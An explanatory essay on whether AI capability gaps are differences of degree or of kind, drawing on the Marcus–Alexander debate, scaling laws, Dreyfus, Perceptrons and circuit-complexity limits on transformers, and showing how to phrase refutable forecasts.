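# Which observations could settle whether AI capability gaps are differences of degree or of kind

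## The dispute and why forecasts depend on it

When an AI system fails at something people find easy, researchers tend to disagree about why. Some think a bigger system with more data will succeed. Others think the design is wrong for the task and someone will have to invent a new one. The dispute goes back at least to the 1960s. It matters most to people who forecast when AI will gain particular abilities, because the two explanations can lead to very different dates.

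One well-documented round began in January 2020, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that produces a likely continuation of a text, and Marcus gave it the openings of simple sentences to complete. In its completions, two trophies plus another made five, four plates with a cookie on each made 24 cookies, and someone who had grown up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. The English was smooth and mostly grammatical, but Marcus thought the system did not understand what it was saying. He wrote that billions of dollars had gone into systems of this sort and that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches".

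In *My Bet* (June 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander copied nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed word for word into an advanced version of its successor, GPT-3. He also tried a similar item alongside each, in case OpenAI, which made both models, had patched in Marcus's examples by hand. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly one grades. Alexander blamed some of the remaining failures on the wording. For example, the model had placed keys left at a pub in the speaker's purse, but when he posed much the same puzzle as an explicit question, it placed them on the table in the bar. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, taken from *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and gave the newer version four and a half out of six.

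Marcus answered a day later in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He granted that the chance of a right answer to any given question had risen, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that the newer models had absorbed more word sequences and still had no model of the world, so anyone who tried could still make them fail. Davis added that Alexander could not have noticed any answers getting worse, because he retested only failed items.

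Marcus and Alexander agreed about most of the observations but disagreed about what they showed. Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined, and Marcus later called it a sucker bet. The bet would not have settled the dispute, because an outcome that both sides expect can't show which side is right.

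### What changes from one model to the next

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer uses the formula to predict what comes next in stretches of text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and much the same design. This is an example of scaling, which means increasing model size, training data or computing power while keeping the method the same.

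Anything else that developers add is a method change. One example is reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Another is chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt could be enough to produce a chain of thought. Marcus noted that this significantly improved GPT-3's results on a couple of well-known benchmarks (fixed, scored sets of test questions used to compare systems). But the method failed the first time Davis tried it. He asked when a dead cow would be alive again, and GPT-3 gave step-by-step reasoning that concluded it would take nine months.

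Developers can also change the harness, the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and tools. A harness may let a model search files, run code and use the results in its next attempt. The same model can score quite differently in different harnesses.

These distinctions already complicate Alexander's retest. The full title of his post credits the improvement to size, but the version of GPT-3 he used differed from GPT-2 in more than size. Marcus called it InstructGPT and mentioned that its training included some reinforcement learning. Nobody can tell from nine prompts how much of the gain came from scaling and how much from the change of method. This hardly affects Alexander's main point, that critics' examples tend to stop working within a year or two, but it leaves open whether scaling alone produced the gain.

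### Degree, kind, and three meanings of "kind"

A gap is a difference of degree if more of the same training, data, computing power or running time would close it. It is a difference of kind if no amount of scaling would let a stated class of systems close it, so that closing it takes a method from outside the class. The answer can depend on which class is stated. For example, a gap might be one of kind for language models that answer without written working, but one of degree for language models that can write working of any length before answering.

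In practice people use "kind" more loosely, for at least three different claims.

Sometimes they mean that the machine gets its answers by a different mechanism from ours. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued this in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*, commenting on the Alexander exchange. He doubted that every scaled-up GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. But even if it did, he wrote, that would not show that human language competence works like a GPT. He is surely right, but this is almost no help in forecasting, because a machine can outperform people without thinking like them, as a chess computer does when it beats a grandmaster by examining millions of positions.

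Sometimes they mean a ceiling, a level of performance that systems of this class will never reach. In his reply, Marcus moved from a claim about mechanism to a claim about a ceiling, arguing that these models will stay unreliable because they lack a causal model of the world. That inference is central to the exchange and needs its own evidence. Alexander answered that whatever hidden quality the GPTs might lack, Marcus's examples had nothing to do with it, since each failure disappeared with the next model. But he acknowledged that if someone upgraded ELIZA, a keyword-matching chatbot from 1966, so that it stopped greeting you in the middle of a conversation, you could still reasonably say that it had no real intelligence.

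Sometimes they mean that someone will have to find a new method. This is a weaker claim than saying that scaling has a ceiling. Scaling might close the gap in principle but cost more than the world can afford, in which case a new method would still be necessary in practice.

Only the ceiling and the new method directly affect forecast dates. A difference of mechanism affects them when it leads to one of the other two, and people who argue from mechanism often don't show that it does.

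### The case for degree

Alexander described his own argument as dumb pattern-matching. Critics list failures, a bigger model fixes them, the critics find slightly harder failures, and the cycle repeats. This track record deserves some weight, but it does little to explain why the pattern holds. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote after GPT-3 came out, gives an explanation.

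Gwern starts from the training task, predicting text, which is a shallow skill at first. He measures error in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions you would still need to ask to identify the next character. Blind guessing gives an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned only the frequencies of letters and spaces gets down to about 5, and one that has learned which words exist gets down to 3 or 4. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and people score about 0.7.

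The mistakes that still separate a good model from a person have very little effect on its score. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the mistake, yet a model that always got such pronouns right would score less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guessed. Mistakes about who is dead, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer, affect the score even less. A model therefore learns spelling and grammar first and common sense last, when little else is left to improve. At that stage memorising is not enough, because the text contains too many different cases, and the most efficient way to predict them all is to learn the rule behind them.

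If Gwern's account is right, GPT-2's combination of good grammar and wrong answers such as "24 cookies" is what one would expect from a system partway through learning, because grammar normally comes first. Marcus took that combination as evidence of a broken design.

The other half of the case is that the error falls predictably. The formula Gwern uses is

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where the loss is average prediction error (in different units from the bits above) and C is the computing power spent on training, in petaflop/s-days, one of which is a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much computing power gives about 1.24. Each tenfold increase takes off roughly a tenth of the loss, and GPT-3 landed where the trend from smaller models said it would.

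The formula predicts average error, not particular abilities. Gwern says he doesn't know what a model at the lower loss could do that GPT-3 could not, and that, as far as he knows, nobody does. He also lists his old reasons for doubting the idea: the subtle material might need more text than exists, or models far larger than any computer could hold. Or abstraction might need an entirely different architecture, in which case present models would level off at poor performance whatever anyone did. That last possibility is a difference of kind in the strict sense, and Gwern thought GPT-3's results had made it much less likely.

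He also distinguishes a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. Under the strong version, once researchers have a suitable architecture, they need only make it bigger. Under the weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece will then scale. Someone who holds the weak version expects new methods but may still forecast fairly early dates.

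### The case for kind

Marcus's best evidence was the pattern in GPT-2's errors. The model did well at naming the languages of famous places, giving Greek for Athens and Italian for Rome. Of the five smaller places he tried, it got only Figueres in Spain right. He also ran a prompt about a man from Delphi several times. The prompt stated that Delphi is in Greece, but GPT-2 answered Greek, then Latin, then Coptic Arabic. A system that had worked out where the man came from should not give such different answers. They look much more like the output of a system that depends on how often similar words appeared in its training data. With more data, such a system could improve on every published example and still do just as badly on anything rare.

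This gives a reason to distrust the track record that Alexander relied on. Training on more data makes more questions familiar to a model, including those used to test earlier models. Marcus and Davis sorted GPT-3's failures by type (biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs). Marcus claimed in 2022 that every type of failure remained, even where models no longer failed on particular examples.

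In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed a hybrid alternative that would combine learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and "cognitive models", meaning internal representations of things and events that a program can consult and update. He has kept to this position, writing in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) after investment of roughly half a trillion dollars.

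The more general argument is much older. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reviewed a field in which researchers had made many confident promises. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program he had built with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus found that research on game playing, problem solving and translation had succeeded quickly at first and then achieved very little. Two leading researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that the first man to climb a tree could, by that definition, claim progress towards the moon.

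The joke contains a real argument. Every metre up the tree is a real gain, but one would see a run of gains whether or not the method could ever reach its goal. Dreyfus asked whether the field was on a continuum, where progress merely gets harder, or had reached a discontinuity. He chose the discontinuity because he thought people relied on abilities that no digital computer could have, such as a vague awareness of the whole chessboard that draws a player's eye to the interesting corner. A machine had to count out the possibilities one by one, and their number grows exponentially. He therefore wrote that a difference in degree between simple and complex problems "turns out in practice to be a difference in kind".

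Seymour Papert mocked these claims in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), and later events have contradicted much of what Dreyfus said. Dreyfus thought computers could handle chess and go only to a small extent, and that no program could translate natural language. His claims were explicitly about digital computers, which now do all three. His narrower claim about counting out, or searching through possible moves, also failed in chess, since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by doing more of it.

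Language is a better case for Dreyfus. The systems that translate well today came from neural networks that learn from examples, not from the rule-based translation programs of 1965. He had allowed for something like this at the end of his paper, where he pointed out that people did eventually make gold from lead, but not by alchemy. He returned to the theme of his tree-climber analogy in 2012 in *A History of First Step Fallacies*. The analogy still holds even though his examples do not, because a run of improvements is not sufficient proof that the gap is one of degree.

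### What follows for dates

If a gap is one of degree, forecasting is mostly extrapolation. Forecasters estimate how much more scale the task needs and how fast companies will supply it. The second estimate can be as wrong as the first. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* suggests that one reason people underestimated progress may be that they misjudged how much money would be invested in AI.

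If the gap is one of kind, we cannot use the trend line to predict when it will close, because the trend tracks a method that will not close it. The date depends on when somebody finds the missing method and how long it takes to make it work. That could take thirty years, or the method could already exist in a laboratory.

A forecaster who is unsure which it is has to average:

P(closed by a date) = P(degree) × P(closed by then, if degree) + P(kind) × P(closed by then, if kind)

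Suppose a gap has an 80% chance of closing within two years if it is one of degree and a 20% chance if it is one of kind. Someone who thinks the gap is 70% likely to be one of degree should then forecast a 62% chance that it closes, while someone who thinks this is 30% likely should forecast 38%. But if a suitable new method is nearly ready, the chance might be 70% even for a gap of kind. The two forecasts would then be 77% and 73%, so the philosophical disagreement would barely affect them.

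People often leave out that last number and take "kind" to mean "not for a long time". The original disputants, Marcus and Alexander, were closer together than their rhetoric suggests. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, his second reply to Alexander in 2022, Marcus put the probability that AI needs one at 90% and gave Alexander's figure as 60%, so both thought a new method was more likely than not to be needed. They disagreed more about what it would be. Marcus put the probability that AI needs symbol manipulation (explicit rules and propositions, as in ordinary programs) at 80%, against Alexander's 34%. He also put the odds of reaching AGI and reliable reasoning by scaling existing kinds of network alone at under 20%.

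Four years later, Marcus declared himself vindicated by an AI success. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he wrote about Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic whose source code had leaked. It runs a language model inside a harness, where he found a 3,167-line file of conventional if-then logic. He argued that Claude Code was better because it combined neural networks with symbols, not because of scaling. The file shows that the symbolic part exists, but finding out how much of the improvement it explains would take a comparison of the same model with and without the surrounding code. If his account is entirely correct, pure language models did need something from outside their class, but engineers supplied it, and anyone who had read "needs a new method" as "won't happen soon" got the date wrong.

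The same thing happened on a larger scale in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and compared it to Deep Blue. He also wrote that it had taken months of expert human guidance and relied on Lean, a symbolic proof-checking system with a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Only a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even if Marcus is right, someone who had bet that a language model could never do it alone could have kept that belief and still missed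 the date by nine years.

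## Writing the claim so that an observation could refute it

Whether Claude's proof refutes the claim that a language model could never prove the Riemann hypothesis alone depends on what "alone" means. The proof refutes the claim if the word allows for a mathematician who steers and a program that checks the steps, but has no bearing on it if the word rules them out. Each side can choose a reading after seeing the proof, and will choose the one that suits it.

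Sceptics can make their claim refutable by stating, before anyone sees a result, that no system of class S, using resources R, will score X or better on tasks T before date D. A single system that does so refutes the claim. The opposite forecast, that some system of the class will reach that score before the date, fails if none does. A correct forecast can't prove a difference of kind, which is supposed to be permanent, but sceptics whose forecast could have failed and didn't deserve more credit than those who never set a deadline.

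### The five blanks

Most of the trouble comes from how the claim defines the class of systems it covers. "Deep learning" includes nearly every learning system of the past decade, so an enthusiast who uses the term can count almost any success. "Pure language models" is too narrow, because successful systems nearly always have some extra part that a sceptic can use to exclude them. It's safer to define the class by what its members lack, such as pictures in their training data or a means of running code. Companies rarely publish their training data, so a claim about the data may need to be tested on an openly documented model.

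The resources a model is allowed to use can reverse a test's result. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Sotala, 2025), Kaj Sotala gave several models a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a three-by-three board and asked for the fewest moves to a target arrangement. In Claude 3.7's solution, pieces vanished and reappeared. GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves, but it is 15. When Sotala instead began by asking Claude how to approach such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the same board, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. The puzzle therefore counts against a claim that these models can solve such problems by reasoning in words, but supports a claim that a model can solve them when it can run code.

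People need to be tested under the same rules as the AI. A reader of the essay tried the puzzle using only typed text, without drawing or copying, and made repeated mistakes before reaching a 15-move answer with 80% confidence.

Attempts and money count as resources too. A system with a 5% chance of success on each independent try has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty, which is impressive only if something can pick out the right answer. As for money, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that a model with a low enough prediction error would have a large share of human abilities, but left open how many tenfold increases in scale it would take to make a model noticeably smarter. If it takes one, scaling matters soon, but if it takes a hundred, the gap will never close even though it is technically one of degree.

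The claim should also specify how the tasks are chosen, so that nobody can pick them to suit a conclusion. Mindgard's *Some AI scribes think it's impossible to hold a wooden ruler* reproduces a chat in which ChatGPT-5.2 Instant kept answering that a ruler gripped in one hand, away from its centre, could not stay horizontal. A sceptic can always search for failures like this, and an enthusiast can always collect correct answers, but neither collection shows how often the model fails. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues avoided hand-picked items in INTUIT, a test of everyday physical and social reasoning, by using a program to generate the short stories. A claim can then be about stories from that generator. Their 147 human participants generally beat four OpenAI models, especially on questions about what objects are for and what people intend.

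The claim needs a numerical pass mark, because words such as "reliably" don't specify one. Sotala complained that models couldn't consistently obey an instruction to ask one question at a time, then found in a brief test that GPT-4.5 seemed to manage it. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 replies in a row that follow the instruction, since a system that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of producing such a run.

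Even an exact score can leave out the difference people are arguing about. nostalgebraist compares ways of getting half marks in a maths test. One student knows half the techniques, while another can do every problem but slips at random, or slips when a question says "solve for X" instead of "find X". Testing for such a difference requires scoring it directly. For instance, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, counts how many actions a system takes as well as whether it finishes. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes an attempt to find a measure for the vaguer charge that models have no picture of the world behind their predictions. In the simplest test, a frog moves along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay", and a system that gets only the calls has to work out the layout. Predictive models do well at this but start to fail as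 the number of dimensions grows. A sceptic who claims that models have no world model could name that measure in advance.

Finally, the claim needs a date. Without one, neither side has to concede, because enthusiasts can always point to the next model and sceptics to the next failure. One of Sotala's readers gave a rough date, saying that it mattered whether the essay's observations would hold up through late 2025, or perhaps the first half of 2026. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage also set an end date for their bet about AI.

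### Three claims, rewritten and judged

In a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that text contains only a tiny part of what we need to know about the world. If you put an object on a table and push the table, he said, the object will obviously move with it. He believed that no text explains this, so a machine trained on text, even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", would never learn it.

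This specifies unusually well which systems the claim covers. LeCun objected to text as the only source of learning. He called learning by prediction our best shot, but wanted machines to do it with video. In 2023 he was still describing the systems he criticised as "purely trained on text", according to Citi Newsroom. But he didn't define what would count as having learned the fact. A refutable version might read: before the end of 2026, no model that has learned only from text, answering without tools, will get 90 out of 100 newly written questions right about objects that rest on, hang from or stick to something that moves.

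LeCun was wrong about the original example. Chatbots now answer it correctly, including text-only ones such as DeepSeek's R1. It stopped being a fair test once the episode was released, because the transcript explains what happens to the object, so the rewritten claim requires new questions. But the premise was weak from the start. A model doesn't need a sentence that states the rule if it can read thousands of stories in which somebody carries a tray across a room and the glasses arrive too. This is Gwern's argument about learning the rule behind the text, applied to LeCun's example.

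Nobody seems to have run the stricter version. The INTUIT results and the ruler chat suggest that some models still had trouble with everyday physics, but doing worse than people does not show that they could never learn it. It would be surprising if the best text-only models of late 2026 scored below 90.

The table was only an example of a wider view, which LeCun still holds. According to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he regards language models as a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence because they can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions. He may be right, but he doesn't tie this wider view to a task, score or date, so the failure of the table example doesn't refute it.

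nostalgebraist's forecast has the opposite problem, because it covers everything. Larger models would be useful and would make fewer mistakes, but they wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning more often, and "little will come of it". nostalgebraist wrote this in July 2021 and posted it that November, with a note withdrawing full endorsement of some of the claims.

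The essay contains one prediction that someone could check. GPT-3 had written a plot summary for the sixth Harry Potter film in which the headmaster, Dumbledore, dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing, before the text turns into a film review. nostalgebraist predicted that with GPT-4, Dumbledore would still die and be reborn, but a little less often. As worded, this could hardly fail, since one resurrection in a million summaries would be enough. Adding a rate would make it testable, for example by predicting that among 1,000 plot summaries of a fixed length, GPT-4 will contradict itself about who is alive at least half as often as GPT-3.

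The broader claim needs a rule for what counts as a new ability, and the essay's own standards make the claim almost impossible to refute. nostalgebraist argued, with some justification, that prompting a model is a poor way to find out what it can do. On most tasks, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on the task. Small models that seemed not to know the order of the American presidents often had the right name among their top ten guesses. But if a correct tenth guess shows that a small model already has an ability, almost nothing a larger model does will count as new.

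A fairer version would pick tasks on which GPT-3 does no better than chance even after extra training, and predict that a larger model of the same design will also do no better than chance. There was evidence against this prediction even before publication. In a note added that November, nostalgebraist acknowledged early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance on two of the four tasks shown improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

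The forecast failed badly as a prediction about the products that people call language models, because their abstract reasoning has produced a good deal. It is much harder to judge as a prediction about scaling alone. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or training method, and later models also learned by reinforcement to reason at length before answering. nostalgebraist wrote only of "larger" models, so anyone who wants to defend the forecast can say it was only about size.

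Sotala's argument is the most careful of the three and the strangest. He listed simple failures, such as the sliding puzzle, repeated losses at noughts and crosses, and a story in which a character touches an item in the pocket of a jacket she has left in a closet. He thought developers could easily train any of these away. He worried that all the existing training had not carried over to such easy tasks, which suggested that AGI would need new breakthroughs. He therefore called the failures strong evidence, but said that if a later model succeeded at every task on his list, this would be "zero evidence" of an ability to reach AGI.

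If failing a test counts as evidence for a view, passing the same test under the same conditions must count against it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a breakthrough is needed, and expects a model to fail a new puzzle with a probability of 90% if it is needed and 60% if it isn't. A failure should raise their estimate to 60%, and a success should lower it to 20%. Sotala's position makes sense only because publication changes the test. Once the puzzle is public, the same person might give the next model a 95% chance of solving it whether or not a breakthrough is needed, so a success wouldn't change their estimate. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model's first attempt at an unpublished puzzle of the same sort.

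Sotala said he would change his mind if scaling went back to improving generalisation at its old rate. He was initially 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but lowered this to at most 30% after a discussion in the comments. By then, readers were reporting that o3 and o4-mini-high had solved the sliding puzzle, o3 by writing a search program.

He also forecast that models would keep improving on benchmarks and on tasks with checkable answers, while "failing to produce much in the way of novel results" or to generalise beyond those areas. A testable version might be that through 2026 models will fail at least half of a fresh set of puzzles that most ten-year-olds can solve, and that no language model will play a leading part in proving a famous open conjecture. The second prediction is now false. Testing the first still requires somebody to write the puzzles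 and keep them private.

Neither outcome would settle whether AGI needs breakthroughs, because the participants in the discussion had not agreed on what a breakthrough is. One commenter expected add-on memory and better training to be enough, and called that integration and improvement. Sotala allowed that memory might be the missing breakthrough, though he guessed it was something else. Both could take the same product launch as confirmation of their views. A usable claim would list in advance which additions count as breakthroughs.

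### What each view predicts

Both sides have made predictions about larger models. Vox Media summed up the optimists' answer to any complaint about language models as "Just wait until we have a bigger one", and reported that LeCun and Marcus expected diminishing returns. In Fortune (2025), Marcus argued that scaling laws are only observations and may stop holding, much as Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, arguably began to slow. He also argued in Communications of the ACM that even the latest reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they were trained on.

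The table restates these positions as predictions about a single gap, for a class of systems that both sides have agreed on. The last column lists results that people often cite but that could fit either view.

| What to observe | If the gap is one of degree | If the gap is one of kind | Fits both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with scale | The score keeps rising towards success while the method stays the same | The score levels off short of success, however large the model | A new product scores higher, after changes to both size and method |
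| Pattern of errors | Errors become rarer and retreat to harder items | Errors persist on easy items that look unfamiliar | Someone finds another silly mistake |
| Success on fresh items | About the same as on published items of equal difficulty | Much lower than on published items, at every size | The model passes the published items |
| What closes the gap | A larger model or a longer run, with nothing else added | Only an addition from outside the class | The gap closes and nobody reports how |
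| Renewed test | The gap stays closed, or more scale closes it again | The gap reopens until someone adds another method or trains for the new test | Scores fall on a new version that people also find harder |

Some rows give stronger evidence than others. Performance that has levelled off may rise again with the next jump in scale, and a steady rise may stop. Fresh test items give better evidence, but a good score on them shows only that the gap has closed, not how. To find out how, researchers need to vary scale and method separately, by testing a small and a large model with and without the new method. If the large model succeeds without it, the gap was one of degree. If the small model fails without it and succeeds with it, the method is sufficient, but more scale might also have worked.

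Most public arguments rely on the last column. Marcus's offer to find plenty of failures in GPT-4 belongs there, as do most announcements of a record score.

### Moving the goalposts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has complained that sceptics keep announcing that deep learning "won't be able to do X" and are quickly proved wrong. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists this among the main lessons of his paper. He accuses the sceptics of choosing a new X after each failed prediction and remaining just as confident.

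The standard reply is that passing a test can show that the test was poor. This is sometimes true, and the best example is the field's most famous test, Alan Turing's imitation game. In 1950 Turing forecast that in about fifty years a computer with a stated amount of memory would play the game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. The forecast specifies nearly everything needed to check it. Biever (2023) reported on an online version from AI21 Labs, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players recognised the bots 60% of the time. Allowing for the shorter conversation, Turing's forecast came true about two decades late, but the argument over whether machines think continued much as before.

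Critics of the test had a reasonable basis for not conceding when a language model passed it, because they had been saying for decades that people are easy to fool. ELIZA had fooled some of its users in 1966, so the test's flaw was known long before any language model passed. Checking whether an objection was raised before the machine passed is probably the best way to tell a fair revision from an evasion. Someone who objects to a test only after a machine passes it should be able to show that the flaw would have mattered if the machine had failed.

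A sceptic who gives an example of something a machine will never do should lose some confidence when a machine does it. LeCun can be criticised for this, because he based his argument on his table example and seems as sure of the conclusion as ever. The criticism doesn't apply to Sotala, who said beforehand that success on his examples wouldn't change his mind. Enthusiasts do something similar to LeCun when they predict that scale will be enough and then claim successes that also required search, tools or a new kind of training.

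Both sides could avoid much of this by writing down, before the test, how much a pass and a failure would each change their probability that the claim is true. Someone may honestly expect no change from a result, but anyone who expects none from either result should find a different test.

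## What proofs of impossibility establish

LeCun, nostalgebraist and Sotala made predictions that a later model could refute. Occasionally a sceptic can instead prove that no system of a stated class will ever manage a task, however large the system gets. Such a proof is the strongest possible evidence for a difference of kind. But it covers only the systems that meet its assumptions, and people often apply proofs to systems that don't.

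### Perceptrons and parity

The best-known example is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s. The most basic perceptron takes inputs that are each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Rosenblatt and his colleagues had shown that training would eventually find the right weights for a task if such weights existed, and Minsky and Papert investigated which tasks have them.

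One of their tasks was parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s is odd. With two inputs, the answer should be yes when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The perceptron then has to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | no | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 and 0 | yes | a > t |
| 0 and 1 | yes | b > t |
| 1 and 1 | no | a + b ≤ t |

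If a and b are both greater than t, then a + b is greater than 2t. The top row requires t to be zero or more, so 2t is at least t, and a + b is greater than t. But the bottom row requires a + b to be at most t. No weights meet all four conditions, so no amount of training data can produce them. Extra inputs don't help, because the two-input problem remains when the others are all 0.

A hidden layer, meaning a row of units between the inputs and the output, removes the limit. One hidden unit can switch on if at least one input is 1, and another only if both are. The output unit subtracts the second unit's signal from the first's and gives 1 if the result is above a half. For the four rows of the table, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required.

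Minsky and Papert proved a more general theorem. They allowed a row of intermediate units but limited how many inputs each could receive, since networks with few connections are much easier to build. They showed that such a perceptron can't compute parity unless at least one intermediate unit receives every input. The two hidden units above meet this condition because each receives both inputs. Adding layers removes the need for such a unit. Two-input parity networks, arranged like a knockout tournament, can compute the parity of 1,024 inputs in ten rounds without any unit receiving more than two signals.

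Researchers in the 1960s knew that networks with more layers could compute any function of this type, but they lacked a good way to train them. In a 1971 report to their funders, Minsky and Papert wrote that virtually nothing was known about one kind of network with a hidden layer, but that they believed "it can do little more than can a low order perceptron". They had not proved this, and it was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that multilayer networks had overcome the problems in the book, and called the earlier pessimism about training them misplaced. The gap was one of kind for the class of networks in the theorem. It took 17 years for a training method to close it, perhaps partly because the book discouraged people from looking for one.

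### Transformers that answer at once

The modern counterpart concerns the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text simultaneously gather information from other positions and update their own numbers. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token.

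Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that a hall full of clerks could solve in the same number of rounds for inputs of every length. In each round, every clerk may look at any number of earlier results, and then answers one simple question about them, such as whether more than half are "yes". A longer input may call for more clerks, as long as their number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In the formal definition, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) set out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the clerks are the gates of a circuit and the rounds are its depth.

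TC0 includes parity, because its circuits can count, and even the multiplication of long numbers, so the trouble models have with multiplication must come from what training finds. The problems that seem to lie outside TC0 are those in which each step depends on the one before. For example, suppose five different cups stand in a row and each instruction in a list rearranges them. Anyone who tracks the cups through each step can give the final order, but TC0 circuits would have to combine the instructions in a fixed number of layers, however long the list. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a string of symbols fits a given grammar.

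The result assumes, among other things, that the numbers inside the network have at most about as many binary digits as it takes to number the positions in the input. For GPT-3, which could read 2,048 tokens, this is 11 digits, and each doubling of the input adds one more. The assumption is reasonable because real models use a fixed 16 or 32 digits. The theorem also concerns only perfect accuracy on sufficiently long inputs, so a model may still solve every short case, or nearly every long one.

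The argument also assumes that the hard problems lie outside TC0, which nobody has proved for most of them. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open the question of whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. Researchers generally believe that P is much larger, but such beliefs can be wrong. Moon's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's models had proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis false. Merrill and Sabharwal's result doesn't depend on that hypothesis. The AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, doesn't supply the missing proof that the hard problems lie outside TC0. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by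 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

Even if all these assumptions hold, whether the gap is one of kind depends on how the claim is worded. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible orders, and measured how long a list of instructions each could follow without writing anything. A transformer with two layers managed about 8 instructions, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight about 110. If the usual beliefs about TC0 are right, no single transformer that answers immediately can handle lists of every length, which is a difference of kind. But failure on lists of 100 instructions looks like a difference of degree, because a few more layers nearly removed it.

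### What writing the steps changes

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit also assumes that the model doesn't read its own output, which is the assumption current products most plainly break. When a model writes a chain of thought, each new token becomes part of the input for another forward pass, so a chain of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 passes in sequence. In the cup problem, it can write down the new order after every instruction, and each update is easy.

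In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much writing intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length (about ten steps for 1,000 tokens), the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as keeping track of shuffled cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those solvable in polynomial time.

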